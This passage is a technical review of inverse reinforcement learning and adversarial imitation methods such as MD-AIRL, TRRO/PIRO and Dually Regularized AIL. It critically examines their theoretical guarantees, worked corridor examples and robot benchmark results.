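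If the methods were equally good and the configurations independent, the chance of 30 or more wins out of 32 would be about one in eight million. The real odds are much less extreme because the configurations share robots, demonstrations and code, so a setting that happened to suit MD-AIRL better could help it in all of them.

Of these experiments, the four-demonstration runs come closest to testing error in estimating a fixed target, because the demonstrations are accurate but few. The published code loads one file of demonstrations for each combination of robot and number of demonstrations. If the experiments did the same, all the runs in a configuration used the same episodes, so the variation between runs doesn't include the estimation error due to the choice of episodes, which mirror descent can't average away.

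The only other learned baseline was behaviour cloning. Han and colleagues used the version of RAIRL whose reward network contains a model of the expert's policy, because its expressiveness was comparable to MD-AIRL's. But in the original RAIRL experiments, the version with an unrestricted reward network did far better on the ant task. MD-AIRL's gain on that task might have been smaller against the stronger version or against GAIL.

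Another possible advantage comes from how MD-AIRL scales its rewards. In the appendices, Han and colleagues recommend subtracting a moving average from the reward, so that the learner has less incentive to prolong an episode or cut it short. This matters for robots whose episodes end when they fall. They don't say whether they did the same for RAIRL.

### Noisy demonstrations

In the last test, Han and colleagues added Gaussian noise to 100 demonstrations for each robot. The table shows the scores at two noise levels.

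| Robot and regulariser | RAIRL, noise 0.01 | MD-AIRL, noise 0.01 | RAIRL, noise 0.5 | MD-AIRL, noise 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, Shannon | 3636 ± 391 | 3669 ± 178 | 3574 ± 508 | 3653 ± 268 |
| Hopper, Tsallis | 3671 ± 322 | 3730 ± 63 | 3576 ± 516 | 3701 ± 206 |
| Walker, Shannon | 2857 ± 940 | 3386 ± 954 | 2451 ± 1393 | 3253 ± 1396 |
| Walker, Tsallis | 2732 ± 1059 | 3624 ± 993 | 2435 ± 1555 | 3094 ± 964 |
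| Half-cheetah, Shannon | 4354 ± 64 | 4373 ± 68 | 4217 ± 661 | 4337 ± 106 |
| Half-cheetah, Tsallis | 4364 ± 68 | 4389 ± 73 | 4217 ± 248 | 4247 ± 267 |
| Ant, Shannon | 4494 ± 383 | 4658 ± 201 | 3778 ± 506 | 4284 ± 330 |
| Ant, Tsallis | 4360 ± 168 | 4705 ± 131 | 3660 ± 509 | 4127 ± 457 |

MD-AIRL has the higher average in all 16 pairs, but the ranges overlap in every pair except the ant with the Tsallis regulariser at the lower noise level. Even a large difference can be uncertain. On the walker with Shannon entropy at noise 0.5, MD-AIRL leads by 802 points, but if the ranges are based on standard deviations over five runs, which the paper doesn't state for this test, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is about −1,200 to +2,800. An 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size would require nearly 50 runs of each method.

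On the half-cheetah, whose episodes don't end when it falls, MD-AIRL's lead is never more than 3%.

The drop in each method's score as the noise increases is a better measure of its tolerance to noise. RAIRL's scores fall by an average of 320 points and MD-AIRL's by 230. MD-AIRL loses less in seven of the eight cases. The exception is the walker with the Tsallis regulariser, where MD-AIRL loses 530 points and RAIRL 297. This is some evidence that MD-AIRL tolerates noise better, but it already had much of its lead on the walker when the noise was almost zero.

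Han and colleagues relate this test to the part of their theory in which estimates of the expert never converge. But noise in the demonstrations also changes the policy being estimated. Suppose the expert sets a motor to 0.3 in some state, and the noise gives the recorded settings a standard deviation of 0.5. With unlimited data, a perfect estimator would recover a policy with that much randomness, and a learner that converged to it would move more erratically than the expert. A higher score could therefore mean that a method followed the demonstrations less closely. Han and colleagues also don't say whether the noise affected the expert's movements or only the recordings.

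Han and colleagues measured how far the learners were from the original, noise-free expert. MD-AIRL was generally closer, which supports the claim that it imitated the expert better. Smaller divergences also went with higher scores. Han and colleagues treat this correlation as support for their theory, but we would expect learners that act more like a good expert to score higher whatever method trained them.

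### Separating the update from the rest of the method

In the robot experiments, MD-AIRL differs from RAIRL in its update, but it also has a separate model of the expert's policy and a second discriminator for states. The part of the reward that mirror descent controls has a weight of at most 0.01, against 1 for the state discriminator's output, so much of the gain could come from the learner visiting states more like the expert's. Han and colleagues don't report a run of MD-AIRL with the step size fixed at 1, which would remove only the averaging, or a version of RAIRL with two discriminators.

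The experiments also leave the learned reward largely untested. Every score measures a policy that trained alongside the reward, so the results are evidence only about imitation. No experiment trains a new agent on the final reward or changes the environment after the reward has been learned.

A search of arXiv and the web found no independent replication and no later comparison that includes MD-AIRL, but it was too brief to rule either out. Han and colleagues released their code, but anyone repeating the robot experiments with it has to supply the expert trajectories. *Variational Online Mirror Descent for Robust Learning in Schrödinger Bridge* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by the same first author, also uses mirror descent with uncertain learning signals. It applies the method to a class of generative models, so its results aren't evidence about whether MD-AIRL works.

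An experimenter could test the claimed effect directly, because the experts are trained agents whose action probabilities are known. In each round, the learner would get a distorted copy of the expert's policy in place of the discriminator's estimate. Some runs would get a new random distortion every round, and others would keep the same one throughout. Each kind of run would be done with a step size fixed at 1 and again with the falling schedule, using the same state discriminator and reward scaling. If the theory is right, small steps should bring the learner closer to the expert when the distortion keeps changing, but not when it stays the same. Even with changing distortions, the benefit might be small, because a policy that learns slowly already averages over many rounds' rewards. Repeating the comparison with the usual learned estimates and many different sets of four demonstrations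 would then show how much of the real estimation error small steps can reduce.

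## What do other methods with controlled reward updates guarantee?

Two recent methods also limit how much the reward can change in one round, and both have proven guarantees. Trust Region Reward Optimization (TRRO, 2025) guarantees that the likelihood of the expert's behaviour never falls, but only because its exact update never changes the reward. Dually Regularized Adversarial Imitation Learning (2026) needs less data than earlier methods to close a regularised version of the imitation gap. However, that gap can be zero even when the learner acts quite differently from the expert.

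### A likelihood that never falls

For a reward $r$, let $\pi_r$ be the optimal policy with an entropy bonus. Chen, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm*, look for the reward that makes the expert's actions most likely under $\pi_r$:

$$\ell(r)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\log\pi_r(a_t\mid s_t)\Big]=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}[r]-\max_\pi\big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]+H(\pi)\big).$$

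The two forms are equal because $\log\pi_r$ is the value of an action minus the value of the state, and the state values cancel in pairs along a path, as in reward shaping. The second form is the negative of the maximum-entropy gap from the start of the report.

To find out how large a change in the reward is certain to help, Chen and colleagues hold the learner at $\pi_{\text{old}}$, the optimal policy for the current reward. This gives an approximation, or *surrogate*:

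$$\ell_{\text{old}}(r)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}[r]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{old}}}[r]-H(\pi_{\text{old}}).$$

An adversarial reward learner maximises the same quantity. At the current reward, the surrogate has the same value and gradient as $\ell$. Elsewhere it is too high, because $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is no longer the best policy for the new reward. Chen and colleagues bound the excess. If no entry of the reward changes by more than $\epsilon$, then

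$$\ell(r)\ge\ell_{\text{old}}(r)-C\epsilon,\qquad C=\frac{|\mathcal A|}{(1-\gamma)^4}\Big[2(1-\gamma)^2+(5-\gamma)R+(2-\gamma)(1+\gamma)\log|\mathcal A|\Big],$$

where $|\mathcal A|$ is the number of actions and $R$ the largest reward allowed. TRRO chooses the reward that maximises the right-hand side. At the current reward that side equals $\ell$, so its maximum can't be lower, and the likelihood can't fall. The argument assumes that the learner finds the exact optimal policy in every round.

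### The penalty allows no change

In the corridor, with two actions, $\gamma=0.9$ and $R=1$, $C$ is about 111,374. Suppose the expert always presses right and TRRO starts from the zero reward, for which the optimal policy chooses each action with equal probability. Changing the reward to $(-\tfrac12,-\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$, which is the true reward minus a constant, would raise the likelihood from −6.93 to −3.02. The surrogate's value is −1.37, which is 1.65 too high. But the penalty for this change is 55,687, so TRRO rejects it.

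TRRO rejects every change to the reward, whatever the environment. If no entry of the reward changes by more than $\epsilon$, each of the two returns in the surrogate changes by at most $\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$. The surrogate can therefore gain at most $2\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$, or $20\epsilon$ in the corridor, which is always less than $C\epsilon$. The likelihood never falls because the reward never changes. Chen and colleagues mention in a footnote that the lower bound may peak at the current reward, which they call a known limitation of such algorithms, but with their value of $C$ it always peaks there.

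A smaller penalty would let the reward move, though slowly. Since the surrogate and $\ell$ have the same gradient at the current reward, the difference between them grows with $\epsilon^2$ instead of $\epsilon$. This difference equals the discounted KL divergence of $\pi_{\text{old}}$ from $\pi_r$, over the states that $\pi_{\text{old}}$ visits. A change of $\epsilon$ in the reward changes the optimal action values by at most $\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$, which limits the total divergence to $\epsilon^2/(2(1-\gamma)^3)$, or $500\epsilon^2$ in the corridor. In the direction of the true reward, the surrogate gains $11.1\epsilon$. The best step is then $\epsilon=0.011$, with a guaranteed gain of 0.06.

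Even a repaired version would only improve the fit to the demonstrations. The expert presses left in cell 2 with probability 0.149. If one of 16 recorded presses there is left, the data are 1.8 times as likely under a policy that presses left with probability 0.0625 as under the expert's own policy. A method that started from the expert's true reward would therefore increase the likelihood by moving away from that reward.

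### Earlier proofs of convergence

Chen and colleagues describe TRRO as the first formal guarantee of stability in IRL. This is right only if stability means that the objective never falls between rounds, because Zeng and colleagues had already proved in 2022 that their method, ML-IRL, converges. Each round of ML-IRL improves the policy once and takes one gradient step on the same likelihood. Chen and colleagues report that a run of $T$ rounds has an error of order $1/T+1/T^{\sigma}$ if the step size is proportional to $T^{-\sigma}$, for some $\sigma$ between 0 and 1. If the reward is linear in its parameters, the likelihood approaches its maximum. The proof also assumes exact policies, as do the mirror-descent theorems that Han and colleagues published in 2022.

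Convergence is more useful here than a guarantee that the likelihood never decreases, which a method could satisfy without improving at all. ML-IRL's likelihood may decrease at some steps, but it increases overall.

### PIRO: the practical version

*Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization* (PIRO) replaces $C$ with an adjustable weight $\mu$. It measures the change in the reward by the square root of the summed squared changes over a sample of state-action pairs, instead of by the largest change. PIRO multiplies $\mu$ by 1.5 for the next round if this distance exceeds 0.75, and divides it by 1.5 if the distance is below 0.33. The policy step runs a few soft actor-critic updates.

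Chen and colleagues compared the two penalties on CartPole, in which a cart balances a pole. The final return was 19.1 with the theoretical $C$ and 313.6 with $\mu$ limited to between 0.001 and 10. They say the theoretical version improved during training, but its exact update doesn't change the reward, so any improvement must have come from inexact optimisation. PIRO's weight was never more than about 1/11,000 of $C$, so the theorem doesn't cover PIRO's result.

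The main experiments used one demonstration per task, except for a task in which a simulated hand turns a pen, which used ten. The table gives average returns over five runs and includes IQ-Learn, which has no separate reward network.

| Task | Expert | PIRO | ML-IRL | IQ-Learn | AIRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 5,926 | 5,967 | 5,383 | 3,590 | 991 |
| Humanoid | 5,501 | 5,955 | 5,573 | 1,848 | 281 |
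| Walker | 5,525 | 5,644 | 4,795 | 3,023 | 73 |
| Hopper | 3,633 | 3,362 | 3,316 | 3,425 | 14 |
| Half-cheetah | 12,266 | 12,587 | 11,873 | 3,826 | 2,251 |
| Ant in small maze | 35.6 | 25.7 | 4.2 | 3.9 | 4.5 |
| Ant in medium maze | 26.9 | 9.4 | 0.9 | 3.4 | 2.6 |
| Ant in large maze | 11.5 | 8.8 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 3.4 |
| Hand with pen | 1,063 | 254 | −251 | −752 | −594 |

PIRO had the best score of the 13 methods on every task except the hopper, where GAIL beat it with 3,536. Several rivals barely learned, including AIRL on the hopper. Chen and colleagues kept the rivals' original hyperparameters but gave every method the same batch sizes and number of training steps, which may have suited some rivals badly. ML-IRL is the most informative comparison because the two methods are so similar. PIRO scored 1% to 18% higher than ML-IRL on the five robots, and its lead was much larger in the mazes.

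The penalty may not have produced this lead. The settings listed for all nine tasks allow one gradient step on the reward per round. That step starts at the current reward, where the distance in the penalty is zero and its gradient is not well defined. Software commonly sets the gradient to zero there. If the experiments used these settings and that convention, the penalty had no effect in any round, whatever the value of $\mu$, and only the learning rate kept the changes small. The lead over ML-IRL would then need another explanation, such as the number of policy updates per round.

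The paper discusses these scores under reward recovery, but they are returns under the true reward and measure only the policy. Two smaller tests evaluate the learned reward itself. In a 7 by 7 grid, where the true reward was minus the distance to a goal, PIRO's state-only reward closely resembled the true one. In a lunar-landing game, the researchers added wind after learning the reward. They call the resulting policy generally robust despite some failures, but they report no success rate and no results for competing methods.

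### Regularising both players

Zhou and colleagues study episodes of $H$ steps, with $N$ demonstrations and $K$ episodes of the learner's own. The learner pays $\tau$ times its KL divergence from a reference policy. If the reference is uniformly random, this is the usual entropy bonus. The reference can also be a cloned policy. The reward learner pays for large rewards. With $J_r^\tau$ for return minus the KL cost, the learner minimises and the reward learner maximises

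$$\mathcal L(\pi,r)=J_r^\tau(\pi_E)-J_r^\tau(\pi)-\frac{\alpha}{2}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\Big(\omega\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}[r_h^2]+(1-\omega)\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r_h^2]\Big).$$

Each step has its own reward $r_h$, between −1 and 1, and $\omega$ divides the penalty between the expert's visits and the learner's.

We can find the best reward against a fixed learner by setting the derivative to zero at each pair. If $\omega=\tfrac12$ and $p$ and $q$ are the expert's and learner's densities at that step,

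$$r=\frac{2}{\alpha}\cdot\frac{p-q}{p+q}=\frac{2}{\alpha}\,(2D^*-1),$$

as long as this lies between −1 and 1. The reward is now a straight-line function of the ideal discriminator's output. With $\alpha=2$, an error of 0.01 in that output changes the reward by 0.02 everywhere, even near 0 and 1, where AIRL's log ratio is so sensitive. An action that never appears in the demonstrations gets −1 instead of minus infinity. Zhou and colleagues point out that the penalty limits the size of the reward but needn't make it smooth, which is what a gradient penalty is for.

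After each episode, mirror descent updates the reward:

$$r_{k+1}=\arg\min_{r}\Big[\langle g_k,r\rangle+\frac{\alpha\rho}{2}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\|r_h-r_{k,h}\|_{k,h}^2\Big].$$

Here $g_k$ is the gradient of the reward learner's loss, estimated from the demonstrations and the latest episode, and $\rho$ is a constant between 0 and 1. The squared distance adds up the changes in reward at every pair the learner has visited, plus the changes at the demonstrated pairs, weighted in proportion to $k$. Rewards at familiar pairs therefore change less and less, while the reward at a newly visited pair can still change a lot. Unlike in MD-AIRL, the limit applies to the whole reward.

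The learner estimates action values by regression on all its past transitions. It adds a bonus where those data leave the value uncertain, to encourage exploration, and then takes the softmax policy around the reference. It outputs a policy drawn at random from all $K$ rounds, paired with the average reward.

### Why the penalty saves data

In the earlier case, an expert ends up in each of two states half the time, but 55 of 100 demonstrations happen to end in state 2. If the learner already matches the expert, the reward learner without a penalty can set the rewards to +1 and −1 and find a gap of 0.10 between their average rewards that is due only to sampling error. With the penalty and $\alpha=1$, its best rewards are about +0.1 and −0.1, and its objective reaches only 0.005.

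With 10,000 demonstrations and an equally unlucky split of 5,050 to 4,950, the false gap is 0.01 without the penalty and 0.00005 with it. Using 100 times as much data therefore shrinks the gap by a factor of 10 without the penalty and by a factor of 100 with it. Sampling error shrinks as $1/\sqrt N$, and a quadratic penalty makes the effect of that error proportional to its square, which shrinks as $1/N$.

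Training reuses the same demonstrations in every round, so each reward depends on the errors in them. In their proof, Zhou and colleagues therefore bound the sampling error for all pairs of rewards in the class at once, which makes the bound hold for whichever rewards training selects. They set $\rho=\tfrac12$, which uses half of the penalty's curvature to keep changes in the reward small and the other half to absorb the sampling error.

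KL regularisation also limits how much errors can harm the policy. If the learner overestimates its action values in some state by up to $x$, it loses at most $x^2/(2\tau)$ there by choosing actions based on those estimates. With $\tau=1$, an error of 0.1 causes a loss of at most 0.005.

Combining the two parts gives a regularised gap of order $1/K+1/N$, up to logarithmic factors, for fixed $\alpha$ and $\tau$. One of these factors is $\log K$, which comes from summing steps that shrink as $1/k$, as in the noisy case of Han and colleagues. The result holds for both stochastic and deterministic experts.

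The guarantee assumes that the class of value functions contains every possible regression target, a condition called *Bellman completeness*. It also assumes that the function classes have a limited *eluder dimension*, which is roughly the number of times a new state-action pair can separate functions that agreed on all the earlier ones. The number of episodes needed includes a factor of $H^5$, which is ten billion for episodes of 100 steps. Zhou and colleagues report no experiments, so their paper doesn't show how the algorithm compares with GAIL or AIRL on a robot.

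### A zero regularised gap with the wrong policy

The theorem bounds the *regularised gap*, which is the most the reward learner could gain by changing the reward plus the most the learner could gain by changing its policy. Both gains are measured in $\mathcal L$, including the penalties.

Suppose the task is a single choice between two buttons. The expert presses right with probability 0.9, the reference policy is random, $\tau=1$, $\alpha=2$ and $\omega=\tfrac12$. Even with unlimited data, the regularised gap reaches zero when the learner presses right with probability 0.64. The learned rewards are then 0.17 for right and −0.56 for left, and the learner would lose more than it gained by moving further from the random policy. If the true reward is 1 for right and 0 for left, the learner earns 0.64 and the expert 0.90. The learned reward is no closer to the truth. The learned rewards differ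 by 0.73, but they would have to differ by 2.20 for an expert with the same entropy bonus to press right 90% of the time.

Lowering $\tau$ to 0.1 raises the learner's probability of pressing right to 0.86. But $\tau$ is in the denominator of the bound, so the part that concerns the policy becomes ten times larger.

A regularised gap of $G$ still implies something about the ordinary imitation gap. If the learner copied the expert exactly, $\mathcal L$ would be zero or negative for every reward. So against the learner's actual policy, no reward can push $\mathcal L$ above $G$. Moving the penalties to the other side gives, for every reward in the class,

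$$J_r(\pi_E)-J_r(\pi)\le G+\tau\kappa_E+\frac{\alpha H}{2},$$

where $\kappa_E$ is the expert's total KL divergence from the reference over an episode. More data reduces only $G$. To guarantee an ordinary gap of $\epsilon$ this way, we have to shrink $G$, $\tau$ and $\alpha$ together in proportion to $\epsilon$. The demonstrations needed grow as $1/(\alpha G)$ and the episodes as $1/(\tau G)$, so both grow as $1/\epsilon^2$, the same rate as without regularisation.

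Zhou and colleagues warn that their rates don't carry over directly to the ordinary gap. They cite a 2024 result by Foster and colleagues that, for general policy classes and stochastic experts, no method can do better than $1/\epsilon^2$ demonstrations in the worst case. A reference policy that accurately clones the expert helps, because it makes $\kappa_E$ small and lets $\tau$ stay large. But if the clone gives zero probability to something the expert occasionally does, $\kappa_E$ is infinite.

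### Bounds on the ordinary gap

Online apprenticeship learning, the mirror-descent method of Shani and colleagues, bounds the ordinary gap. According to Zhou and colleagues, its total regret over $K$ episodes grows as $\sqrt K$, so the average falls as $1/\sqrt K$, with a further error from the finite set of demonstrations.

OPT-AIL, from 2024, extends this kind of guarantee beyond finite tables of states. It updates the reward with an online-learning algorithm and uses optimistic value estimates to explore. It needs on the order of $1/\epsilon^2$ demonstrations and $1/\epsilon^2$ episodes.

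### Mirror descent on the policy

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with the Average Reward Criterion* (Wu, Ke and Wu, 2023) uses mirror descent for the reinforcement-learning half of the problem. Its method, *inverse policy mirror descent*, maximises the average reward per step, with no discount factor. Each policy update minimises the estimated future cost plus the Bregman divergence from the previous policy. The reward is a weighted sum of known features, as in Abbeel and Ng's work. The method updates the weights after each partial improvement of the policy, so it never has to solve a full reinforcement-learning problem.

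They state that solving the maximum-entropy IRL problem to accuracy $\epsilon$ takes on the order of $1/\epsilon^2$ steps. With a fixed reward, optimising the policy takes about $1/\epsilon$ steps if the regularised problem is strongly convex, and $1/\epsilon^2$ if it is only convex. If it isn't convex, the policy may stop improving at a suboptimal point. In the convex cases, the bound also includes a term for errors in the learned action values, which more steps don't remove.

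The proofs require every allowed policy to keep returning to every state. The corridor doesn't meet this condition, because an agent that always presses right never leaves cell 3. A robot that can fall and not get up doesn't meet it either.

### Methods without a reward player

IQ-Learn (2021) and LS-IQ (2023) train a single network for the action values $Q$ instead of alternating between reward and policy. The policy is the softmax of $Q$, and rearranging the softmax equations gives the reward, $r_Q(s,a)=Q(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')]$, where $V$ is the logarithm of the sum of the exponentiated action values. Chen and colleagues show that, without its regulariser, the objective is the expert's total $r_Q$ minus the value of the starting state.

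Along the expert's path, the state values again cancel in pairs, and this objective becomes the log-likelihood of the expert's actions under the softmax policy, which is the behaviour cloning objective. Adding any number to all the $Q$ values in one state leaves the objective unchanged, so on its own it cannot determine which of the many rewards to prefer. The environment's transitions matter only through the penalty on $r_Q$. LS-IQ uses the same quadratic penalty as Zhou and colleagues with $\omega=\tfrac12$, which keeps its rewards bounded.

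With one network, the policy and reward are not trained against each other, so there is no obvious way for them to start oscillating. But $Q$ depends on the environment in which the expert acted. Chen and colleagues note that rewards derived from $Q$ can be inaccurate when the dynamics change, so they chose an explicit reward network.

### The guarantees side by side

In the table, $\epsilon$ is the permitted error in whatever quantity the method bounds.

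| Method | Updated gradually | Bounded | Data needed | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MD-AIRL | Target policy and its matching reward | Regret against the estimated expert | Not part of the bound | Exact policies; errors that average out over rounds |
| TRRO | Reward | Fall in likelihood (none) | Exact averages for the expert | Exact policies; finite actions; bounded rewards |
| Dually Regularized AIL | Reward | Regularised gap | $1/\epsilon$ demonstrations and $1/\epsilon$ episodes | Fixed $\alpha$ and $\tau$; Bellman completeness |
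| Online apprenticeship learning | Policy and costs | Ordinary gap | $1/\epsilon^2$ episodes, plus an error from the demonstrations | Finite states and actions |
| OPT-AIL | Reward | Ordinary gap | $1/\epsilon^2$ demonstrations and $1/\epsilon^2$ episodes | Function classes of limited complexity |
| Inverse policy mirror descent | Policy and reward weights | Error in solving the maximum-entropy problem | $1/\epsilon^2$ steps | Linear reward; every policy keeps visiting every state |
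| LS-IQ | Action values | Size of the reward | No rate in Zhou and colleagues' comparison | Entropy bonus |

None of the quantities in the third column is a distance to the expert's true reward, and no method could bound that distance for every expert. If two rewards a distance $d$ apart produce the same behaviour, any reward a method returns is at least $d/2$ from one of them. In the corridor, the true reward and AIRL's advantage both explain the expert with an entropy bonus, but they differ by 2.34 for pressing left in cell 3. Any value a method returns for that press is off by at least 1.17 from one of them, even with unlimited demonstrations.

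Restricting the reward can remove this ambiguity. Wu and colleagues assume a linear reward and report that their method recovered rewards with noticeably less error in their experiments. If we knew that only cell 3 of the corridor could carry a reward, the frequencies of the expert's button presses would determine its size, and we could bound the error. The bound would depend on that knowledge being correct, which mirror descent and trust regions do not check.
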